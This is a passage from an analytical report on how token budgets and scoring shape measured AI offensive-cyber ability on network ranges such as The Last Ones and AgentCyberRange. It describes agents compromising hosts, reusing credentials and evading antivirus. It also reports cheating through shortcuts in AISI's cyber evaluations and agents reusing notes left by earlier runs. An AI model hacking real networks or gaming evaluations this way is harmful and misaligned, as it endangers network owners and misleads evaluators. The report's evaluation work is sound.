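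The counts may also overstate how often an agent can complete the full planted route, because some of the finished runs may have used shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and its April and May posts do not describe the paths that the finished runs took through The Last Ones.

### Why the first Cooling Tower result was uninformative

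Mythos Preview stalled in the IT part of Cooling Tower in April, so its runs never tested its skill with the industrial controls. The chance of finishing the range is the chance of getting through the IT part times the chance of completing the industrial part after reaching it. If no run gets through the IT part, the chance of completing the industrial part could be anything from 0 to 1.

The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. AISI did not report where the other seven runs stopped, but the checkpoint completed the industrial part in at least 30% of the runs that reached it. The rate would be 60%, for example, if only five runs got that far.

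GPT-5.5 did not solve AISI's industrial range, according to its system card, the report on abilities and safety that OpenAI published with the model in April 2026. Each run was again limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI observed that performance was still improving up to that limit. As with Mythos Preview's failure, readers who don't know where the runs stopped can't tell whether GPT-5.5 struggled with the industrial equipment or with the office network in front of it.

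Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also contains range results from outside testers. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the card, lists two of them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of the testers' private ranges, which had weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than 10 hours. The newsletter kenhuangus gives the same account. The corporate simulation may be The Last Ones, so a tally of the model's successes could count the same result twice. However, neither account names the simulation, and AISI's estimate for The Last Ones is 20 hours.

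### AgentCyberRange

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University tested six agents on a more varied set of networks. *AgentCyberRange* describes eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, 43 on a planted route and 113 decoys. In the main condition, the agent receives only the address of an entry point, so it has to break in before it can move between hosts. Each agent had three runs per range, each limited to 500 actions and two hours.

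Some of these ranges also have active defences, unlike The Last Ones. They may contain antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake targets that reveal an intruder. Some hosts restart periodically, so an agent loses its access unless it has set up a lasting way back in. In some ranges, another AI agent defends the network and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, scored highest at 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 followed with 15.0%, and the four Chinese models scored between 5.7% and 13.0%. These percentages appear to measure the share of hosts captured rather than the share of ranges finished. The researchers' software checks for markers on individual hosts, and almost all of the published rates match fractions of 41 targets, which is close to the 43 hosts on the planted routes. If this interpretation is right, GPT-5.5 captured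 an average of 13 of the 41 targets in each pass through the eight ranges.

Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left those runs out of its score. Eight ranges with three runs each make 24 runs, so this removed about half of the sample. The exclusions would raise the score if the model refused more often on the harder ranges, and lower it if the model refused more often on the easier ones. The score also doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around its refusals.

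Results varied widely between runs and between ranges. GPT-5.5 captured 43.9% of the targets in at least one of its three runs, well above its average of 31.7%. On one host, it failed in one run with an off-the-shelf attack tool, but in another run it wrote its own attack program and eventually succeeded. The best agents captured almost everything in some ranges and got no further than the entry point in others.

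In one run, GPT-5.5 took over a reporting server at the edge of the network and found an administrator's login for a website in the next segment. It then opened a tunnel into that segment, logged in to the website, gained full control of its host, and compromised a server in a third segment. The model could have recovered the credentials needed for the final target from that server, but it did not, so it never finished the attack.

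Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in another range, where agents took over a company wiki but did not search it systematically for the login to the firm's code repository, so they never saw the source code that would have revealed a flaw in the next application. Agents also spent much of their effort on hosts with nothing to exploit. An experienced human tester would have ranked the hosts by how promising they were.

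Hints helped only when they were specific. A network map made little difference to several agents, but naming the weaknesses and giving details such as where to find leaked credentials raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%. Results on RangeBench were similar.

The defences detected the agents but did not stop them. When antivirus software deleted a file that gave an agent control of a host, the agent could alter the file and quickly get back in. However, agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and warnings in the logs, which a real security team might have acted on.

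PentestGPT-V2, an agent with a scaffold designed for hacking, also failed the wiki tasks that no other agent had solved, and for much the same reasons. This does little to contradict Incalmo's success, because Incalmo's programs supplied working attacks on known vulnerabilities, whereas here the agents failed to recognise which information on a captured host mattered. The researchers tested PentestGPT-V2 only on these tasks, so the result does not show whether its scaffold would have helped on easier ones.

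### The results side by side

In the table, rows with different letters cannot be compared, because the ranges and usually the scoring rules differ.

| Group | Range | Agent | Runs, limit and start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MHBench, 40 networks | Claude Sonnet 4 with ExpertPromptShell | 5 runs per network, 75 minutes, from outside | At least one key asset on 3 networks |
| A | MHBench, 40 networks | Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo | As above | At least one key asset on 37 networks |
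| B | CAIBench ranges | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scored on single attempts | 50% success |
| C | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 runs, 100 million tokens, from inside | None finished, average 16 of 32 steps |
| C | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | As above | 3 finished, average 22 of 32 steps |
| C | The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | As above | 6 finished |
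| C | The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | As above | 3 finished |
| D | Cooling Tower, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million tokens, from inside | Not finished, stalled in the IT part |
| D | Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 runs, 100 million tokens, from inside | 3 finished |
| D | Cooling Tower, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 100 million tokens, from inside | Not finished |
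| E | AgentCyberRange, 8 ranges | GPT-5.5 with Codex | 3 runs per range, 500 actions and 2 hours, from outside | 31.7% of targets |
| E | AgentCyberRange, 8 ranges | GPT-5.5 with Codex and detailed hints | As above, plus a map and named weaknesses | 46.3% of targets |
| E | AgentCyberRange, 8 ranges | Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | As the first row of group E, with 12 refusals excluded | 15.0% of targets |
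| F | Outside testers' private range | Claude Mythos Preview | From Anthropic's system card, by secondary accounts | Finished |

The comparisons are clearest where the evaluators changed only one thing. The two MHBench rows differ only in the scaffold, and the two GPT-5.5 rows for AgentCyberRange differ only in the information the agent received. The rows for The Last Ones compare models on the same network with the same token limit, although each row is based on only ten runs.

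GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 30% of its runs and scored 31.7% on AgentCyberRange, but the similarity is a coincidence. The first figure is the share of runs in which it completed the whole attack, starting inside an undefended network. The second is the share of hosts it captured, in runs that began outside the network and sometimes faced defences. The budgets also differ. GPT-5.5's runs on AgentCyberRange lasted 85 minutes on average and used about 37 million tokens, if the paper's cost column is in tokens. The planted routes on AgentCyberRange have three to six hosts each, so an agent that captured two hosts on every route would hold 16 of the 43, or 37%, without finishing any range.

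## Why does the token limit change the score?

In its July 2026 post *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that none of the models it tested could complete the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had limited each run to 25 million tokens instead of 100 million, the same model, Mythos Preview, would have had completion rates of 0% instead of 30% and 60%.

### Stopping an unfinished run

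Let *T* be the number of tokens a run needs to reach a given step. *T* varies from run to run and is infinite for a run that would never reach the step. With a budget of *B* tokens, a run gets credit for the step only if *T* ≤ *B*, so the score at that budget is the share of runs with *T* ≤ *B*. A larger budget can raise this share but never lower it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) applies the same rule to whole runs. If run *i* ends with score *sᵢ*, which it first reached after *κᵢ* tokens, it counts as *sᵢ* at any budget *t* ≥ *κᵢ* and as 0 at smaller budgets. The score curve plots the average over all runs against *t*. For a range with 32 steps, the average number of steps completed within budget *B* is P(*T₁* ≤ *B*) + P(*T₂* ≤ *B*) + … + P(*T₃₂* ≤ *B*), where each term is the share of runs that completed that step within the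 budget.

When the budget stops a run before a step, the evaluator learns only that *T* is greater than *B*. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive has the same problem, because the researchers know only that those patients survived at least until the end. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), a paper on predicting how long agents need for a task, writes the observed quantity as min(*T*, *C*), where *C* is the cutoff. If the observed value is *C*, the agent might have needed a few more tokens, ten times as many, or an infinite number.

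An agent that runs out of tokens during a step might have completed it with a higher limit. If the agent gives up with most of its budget left, a higher limit alone would not have changed the outcome. A completion rate counts both runs as failures.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, attack a range with 32 steps. A and B need 2 million tokens per step, but B cannot solve step 9, however long it tries. C can solve every step but needs 4 million tokens for each.

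| Budget (tokens) | Steps completed by A | Steps completed by B | Steps completed by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 million | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 64 million | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| 100 million | 32 | 8 | 25 |

At 10 million tokens, A and B have the same score, with no visible difference in their results. They remain tied until A completes step 9 at 18 million. By 100 million, A has finished the range with tokens left over, while B has still completed only 8 steps.

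Strictly speaking, B's run at 100 million tokens is censored too. An evaluator who didn't know how the example was set up would know only that B needs more than 100 million tokens to complete step 9. But B spent 84 million tokens on that step, after needing 2 million for each of the others, which is good evidence of a real obstacle. At 10 million tokens there was no such evidence, because B had not yet reached step 9.

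The limit can also reverse a ranking. Agent C is well behind B at 10 million tokens but completes about three times as many steps as B at 100 million. Both rankings are correct at their own limits. Someone limited to 10 million tokens would get further with B, but C is the greater concern if the attacker is well funded.

Some real models behave like B. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports on an international joint testing exercise, describes an unnamed "Model E" tested on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges. The model hit the token limit in about 81% of the tasks it failed, but when the testers simulated a range of budgets, substantially larger ones barely raised its success rate. The testers suspected that it was spending its tokens without getting closer to a solution. Hitting the limit doesn't show whether a censored run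 was close to success or stuck.

The same limit can also cut off one model far more often than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of agents that lay out electronic circuits, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. A longer limit might have raised Flash's score but would not have changed Astra's, so part of the gap between their scores may be due to a difference in speed.

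That limit was in minutes rather than tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on long automated research projects, points out that elapsed time mixes the model's response time with delays in the testing software, and that several agents working in parallel can use more computation in an hour than one agent can. It therefore counts all the tokens that the models read and write, as AISI does. The same objection applies to the one-hour limit on RangeBench and the two-hour limit on AgentCyberRange, since a slow connection to a model could have lowered its score.

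### Reading a curve from long runs

Evaluators can run an agent with a limit of 100 million tokens, record when it completes each step, and check how far it had got at 10 million, instead of running a separate experiment for each budget. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, the score at the 10-million mark matches the score of a run limited to 10 million only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened, and not on what it expects to happen later.

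An agent that knows it has only 10 million tokens might try the most likely login first, while one that knows it has 100 million might start by searching every shared folder. The agent's score 10 million tokens into a 100-million-token run could therefore understate what it would achieve with a budget of 10 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

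### The March 2026 study

Evaluators once had good reason to keep token limits modest, because earlier models lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. A larger budget usually raised the cost of a test without raising the score. AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

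Runs this long exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At 2,000 new tokens per turn, the record fills a 200,000-token window after 100 turns. By then the run has used about 10 million tokens, including those the model rereads each turn. Without some way to continue, the run could not use the remaining 40 million. AISI used context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier work to fit in the window, and Irregular used a similar method. In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, compaction begins when the record passes 130,000 tokens. The model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns.

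Both older and newer models solved more tasks with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

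AISI's success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. At the same rate, going from 30% to 60% would take another 5.6 doublings, which would bring the budget to about 2.4 billion tokens.

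Individual runs were still cheap at the budgets that AISI and Irregular tested. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. The total rises because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular proposed choosing a limit using cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

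The study has several limits, most of which AISI acknowledges. It covers only cyber tasks, and AISI cites results from METR suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. It can't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used extra tokens. The samples were large enough to show that scores rise with the budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the exact shape of the curves is uncertain. Scores also can't keep rising logarithmically forever, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

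Research outside cybersecurity gives some support for the general pattern. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports tests of four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept finding better solutions throughout that range. But after an initial period of faster improvement, they gained less from each tenfold increase in tokens, so at large budgets they improved no faster than the logarithmic pattern and sometimes more slowly.

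### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, examined score curves on seven benchmarks. Two were cyber tests, and for these they reused AISI's existing data. Ten models had attempted 71 narrow tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones with a limit of up to 100 million. Each model had five runs per task. The agents learned whether they had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress.

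On the narrow tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the scores of three of the five models were still rising at 100 million. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one. The Mythos Preview result does not fit AISI's statement in May 2026 that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

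McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as "still rising" if, over the last doubling of the token budget, the score rose at a rate of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This threshold is low. Five runs on each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would meet it. On The Last Ones, one extra step in one of five runs would be enough. A rising curve does mean that the final score is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens, which the researchers call a "budget-censored lower bound", but another doubling might not make much difference.

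On other benchmarks, the effect of the limit varied greatly:

- On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, an increase from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.
- On HealthBench, which grades medical advice, an increase from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added only 0.3 points.

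AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. If so, scores on ranges should be especially sensitive to the token limit, because a range gives the agent frequent feedback, such as whether a login worked or a host responded.

Readers often can't tell how much the token limit affected a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources across the seven benchmarks, and 42 of them did not state a token budget.

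### Longer tasks need more tokens

A low token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. In its July post, AISI compared the number of tokens agents needed with the time a skilled person would need on 78 of its own narrow cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. It found a power law: the number of tokens is roughly proportional to *hᵅ*, where *h* is the human time and *α* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and one that takes ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many.

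Longer tasks take more tokens even when AISI counts only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. AISI infers that this minimum depends on the work the task requires, and that wasted effort can't fully explain the difference. This would also explain why scores rise smoothly with the token budget, since each increase would let agents complete slightly longer tasks.

AISI says its detailed analysis is forthcoming, and its published figures are rough. It estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even an exponent of 1.0 would multiply the tokens by only 2,400, while going from thousands to billions normally means multiplying them by about a million.

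The limit may also distort the exponent. A task that needs more tokens than the evaluator allowed never appears among the successes, so the data omit the long tasks that need the most tokens. That would tend to make the exponent look lower than it is. But agents solve short tasks more often, which gives them more chances to solve one with unusually few tokens, and this would tend to make the exponent look higher.

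The 30-million-token figure for The Last Ones fits the power law fairly well. AISI estimates that the range would take an expert 20 hours, so exponents of 1.0 and 0.7 imply that a one-hour task would take 1.5 million or 3.7 million tokens, respectively, which agrees with AISI's "millions". But 30 million is only the lowest budget at which AISI saw a success, from a small number of models and finished runs, and a more efficient model could finish with fewer tokens.

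Recent models have done better on narrow tasks than the power law predicts. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the narrow tasks that take an expert more than 8 hours, and did so on every attempt, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, an 8-hour task would need 12 million. A range may therefore need many more tokens than a narrow task of similar length, perhaps because the agent has to search several hosts and read the results. The human times are too uncertain to tell how many more.

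### The effect on measured progress

AISI summarises a model's skill at narrow tasks with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Those success rates depend on the token limit, so the horizon does too. In the July post, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best available models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

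Tokens were probably not the only obstacle. The limit rose 20-fold, which under AISI's power law should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon at the frontier grew only sevenfold. The shortfall may come from failures that more tokens would not have prevented. The comparison is rough, though, because AISI's chart of the power law shows the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success in four attempts out of five.

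The figures of 2 and 14 hours are both uncertain. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. In May, AISI could not calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token limit. The 2-hour horizon at that limit seems too short if the best models solved nearly every task of over 8 hours with 2.5 million tokens. The fitted curve also accounts for failures on shorter tasks, which may explain the difference, but AISI does not reconcile the two results in its July post.

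The token limit also changes how fast AI agents appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 158-fold. AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, also at 2.5 million tokens, isn't directly comparable because it covers a longer period from late 2024 and ends before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

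The trend is steeper at the higher limit because newer models gain more from extra tokens. They can solve harder tasks, and this ability often shows only at a high limit. They are also more efficient, which helps at any limit and should make them run out of tokens less often. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two effects on AISI's narrow tasks. For tasks of average difficulty, the number of output tokens a model needed for a task it could solve fell by about three quarters between the oldest and the newest model. The chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty, meaning in at least two of five runs, rose by about 49 percentage points. Many of the newly solvable tasks were hard.

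This may not be true outside cybersecurity. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reports in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues' results partly support this. The models' release order almost exactly matched the steepness of their curves on the narrow cyber tasks, but had little or no relationship to it on SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and a set of difficult academic questions.

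The estimate of 60% also depends heavily on the least certain data, so the direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size. The newest models at the highest token limit solve almost every task in the suite, so their horizons are extrapolated, and these points most affect the slope of the trend.

### Why AISI keeps the low limit

AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend estimates in May, although it has shown that this limit understates what models can do. It gives two reasons. A trend over several years makes sense only if every model had the same allowance, and the low limit makes models fail often enough for AISI to fit a curve and measure their horizons. METR also lists the second reason for fixing a budget, since a lower one can separate models that would otherwise all score near the top.

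A trend measured at 2.5 million tokens can miss progress at larger budgets, because a model may get much better at using 50 million tokens while hardly improving at 2.5 million. A low limit also becomes less realistic as prices fall. If the price per token drops by a factor of 20, an attacker can buy 50 million tokens for what 2.5 million used to cost. AISI now tests models at several budgets, using very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its tests.

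All of these time horizons come from narrow tasks. In May, AISI left ranges out of the estimates because it had only two, too few to fit a curve of success against task length. There is no established way to convert a horizon on narrow tasks into a completion rate on a range, so a 14-hour horizon does not mean that a model would finish a 14-hour range in 80% of its runs.

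## Why do some agents stop improving, and what budget is enough?

An agent reaches a plateau when more tokens no longer raise its score, which can happen at any score. A range reaches its ceiling when agents finish it in nearly every run, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Both look like flat lines on a chart, but an agent on a plateau may still have room to improve. For example, an agent that always stops at step 11 of The Last Ones, a 32-step range, has 21 steps left.

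In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, both models that levelled off on The Last Ones averaged fewer than the full 32 steps. Even Mythos Preview's high average fell short, and such an average can mislead. If six runs finished and four stopped at step 20, the average would be 27.2 steps. No run would have stopped near step 27, so an evaluator looking for an obstacle at step 28 would not find one.

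The rules of a test can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a limit on turns or time. In their main experiments, which did not include the cyber tests, a separate model ended a run once the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When agents got no feedback on their answers, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on four of the five benchmarks. Those runs could not raise the curve afterwards, though an agent that keeps repeating itself probably would not have improved much. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 39% of the failed runs with feedback ended because the agent ran out of tokens. Evaluators should check how the runs ended before they interpret a flat curve.

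### GLM-5.2 at step 11

In July 2026, AISI compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models on The Last Ones. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

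AISI cautions that the curves alone cannot show why a model stalls. The model may lack the cyber skill for a particular step or be unable to sustain planning and execution over a long attack. On 70 narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. Opus 4.6 was still its closest match when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks. If the two models have similar skills on single tasks, and both can use a large budget on them, the gap on the range more likely comes from the length of the attack.

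The clue is weak because an average over 96 tasks can hide one missing skill. Step 12 may require a technique that few of those tasks test. AISI also did little to adapt its set-up to the open models, so some of GLM-5.2's difficulty may come from the scaffold.

A later evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, leaves the same ambiguity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model well below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps require both longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so we can't tell from the step where a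 model stops which of the two held it back.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* favours the explanation based on long attacks. Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own private scenarios and judged that the model trails frontier models more in reliability, efficiency and coherence over a long operation than in basic cyber knowledge. Because this judgement concerns a different model, it makes the same explanation more plausible for GLM-5.2 but does not establish it.

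Evaluators could test this more directly by starting GLM-5.2 from the state the range reaches after step 11, with a short, accurate list of what an attacker would know by then. If it still failed at step 12, it would probably lack the skill, but if it succeeded, the long record of its earlier work was probably the problem. AISI's post does not report such a test.

### What the logs can reveal

There are at least six possible causes of a stall, and they leave different traces in the log of a run.

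| Cause | What the log would contain | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| A missing skill at one step | The right target and a sensible plan, then varied attempts that all fail | Supply a working tool for that step |
| Lost track of earlier findings | A second search for something already found, or a password used on the wrong host | Restart from the same point with a list of findings |
| Repeated failed approaches | Nearly identical commands followed by the same error | Restart with a note of what has failed |
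| Poor compaction | A fact that appears before a summary and is missing after it | Put the fact back and continue |
| Giving up early | Refusals, requests for help or claims that the task is impossible, with few tool calls | Change the instructions and rerun |
| A fault in the range | A correct action that gets the wrong response | Run the designers' solver on the same copy of the range |

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined 200 logs of failed attempts, 40 from each of five automated hacking systems. In 42% of them, the agent described the right attack but failed to carry it out, for instance because it got a tool's syntax wrong. Better tools or documentation can fix many such failures. The other failures came from searching poorly or losing track, and they persisted even when the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed. The proportions may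 differ on a range with 32 steps, where an agent has much more to keep track of.

Agents lose track in several ways. Some find a password early but no longer have it when they need it. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes a hacking system called VulnBot that mistook its own machine for the target and searched it for the flag. VulnBot also repeated stages it had already completed, and sometimes declared a stage finished after only working out how to do it. *Staying on the Attack Path* argues that none of these failures came from a lack of budget, because failed tasks used an average of about 32.8 of the 40 permitted rounds. But some failed tasks may have used all 40 rounds, so the average doesn't rule out budget as a cause. The evaluators would need to report the number of rounds used in each failed task.

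*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) found that extra memory improved neither of two hacking systems, an older one with an openly available model and a newer one with a frontier model. The extra memory also nearly tripled the older system's reasoning time per cycle. In the failures that the researchers could inspect, the evidence for a way forward was still in the record, but the agent had not acted on it. This suggests that lost findings were not the main obstacle.

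This result does not rule out memory problems on long ranges. The newer system finished every attack chain, so extra memory could not have raised its completion rate. All its findings also stayed in view, whereas a run of 100 million tokens requires repeatedly shortening the record. The study does suggest that when an agent stalls, evaluators can check whether the text the model was reading at that moment contained the fact it needed. If it did, the agent failed to recognise the fact's value or to act on it, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done on AgentCyberRange when it took over a server and left the credentials there. If the fact is missing, the agent or its scaffold lost it.

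Compaction can lose facts even if each summary is good. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record, compaction begins at 130,000 tokens, and each summary is 10,000 tokens. The model reads about 4.3 million tokens between summaries, so a run of 100 million tokens includes about 23 of them. If each summary has a 97% chance of keeping a particular password, a password from the start of the run has only about a 50% chance of surviving to the end. Models do leave out important details when they summarise. VulnBot once found a flag in the middle of a long output and reported only that it had collected some information about the system. An agent can guard against this by saving its findings to a file, if it later reads the file.

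Repetition is easier to spot because a program can search the log for similar commands. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found loops, lost context and misused tools across several designs of hacking agent. More tokens do little to help an agent stuck in a loop. Agents also make the opposite mistake, switching between approaches without pursuing any far enough. Evaluators can distinguish these mistakes by measuring how many tokens the agent spent on each route.

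An agent can give up early and still use many tokens, so evaluators who only count tokens may think it kept working on the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 logs from nine anonymous models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 narrow cyber tasks. Three models would stop working on a task after an initial attempt and write messages saying it was impossible or asking the user for help. Another refused the task in about 30% of its attempts but kept repeating the refusal, usually through the answer-submission tool, until the log was around 800 messages long. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether that model could solve the tasks it had never tried. The two newest models hardly ever gave up, so the problem may have become less common, although one of them still refused some tasks.

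When every model stops at the same step, the range may be faulty or the step may just be hard. Running the designers' solver on the same copy of the range that the agent used can show which. If the solver works on a fresh copy but fails on the used one, the range was probably damaged during the run. The agent may have locked an account or crashed a service, in which case no number of extra tokens would let it finish.

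### One long run or many short ones

A budget of 100 million tokens allows one long run or ten runs of 10 million. No model AISI tested has finished the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so the ten short runs, each starting again at the first step, would all run out of tokens before the end.

Repeated runs become useful once each one is long enough to finish. If every run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. However, ten runs limited to 100 million tokens each can use up to a billion tokens in total, ten times the limit for a single run.

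The 97% chance of at least one success in ten runs assumes that Mythos Preview succeeds in 30% of runs. That rate comes from 3 successes in 10 runs, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten further runs is about 50%, and at 65% a success is almost certain. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, but in July 2026 some of AISI's agents used accounts and notes that earlier agents had left online.

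Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* runs pass@*k*. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimate it from *n* completed runs, of which *c* succeeded, as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. With 3 successes in 10 runs, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. At *k* = 10 the formula gives 100%, simply because the ten observed runs included a success. To estimate pass@10 with any confidence, an evaluator needs many more than ten runs.

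McFadyen and colleagues compared long and short runs with the same total number of tokens on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets they tested, replacing one long run with ten shorter ones raised the score by 28 percentage points on HealthBench's medical questions and by 19 on a set of difficult academic questions. The gain was only 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten runs overtook the single run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

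The comparison did not include cyber tests, but a cyber range has more in common with TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro than with a list of questions. Evaluators with a limited budget should therefore make each run long enough to finish before they add more runs.

Evaluators can restore a range after each run and repeat the attack, but a real attacker may not be able to. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They put attacks on networks in the second group, where they count only the first attempt. For an attack on one particular company, a completion rate of 30% per run is therefore more relevant than the 97% chance of at least one success in ten runs. The 97% better fits a criminal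 who would be content to break into any one of ten similar companies.

### Cost per success

Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

The price of a run is a poor guide to the price of a successful attack. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the cost of one Opus run, but those runs would not complete the attack if they all stopped early. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Sonnet 4.5, which had itself levelled off at a low score. A cheaper model does save a lot on tasks it can complete. On tasks that both models solved at every attempt, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

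The number of tokens used per success, including those used in failed runs, depends on the token limit. Suppose an agent attacks a range ten times. Three runs succeed, after 20, 40 and 60 million tokens, and the other seven would continue until they reach the limit.

| Limit per run | Successes | Tokens used by all ten runs | Tokens per success |
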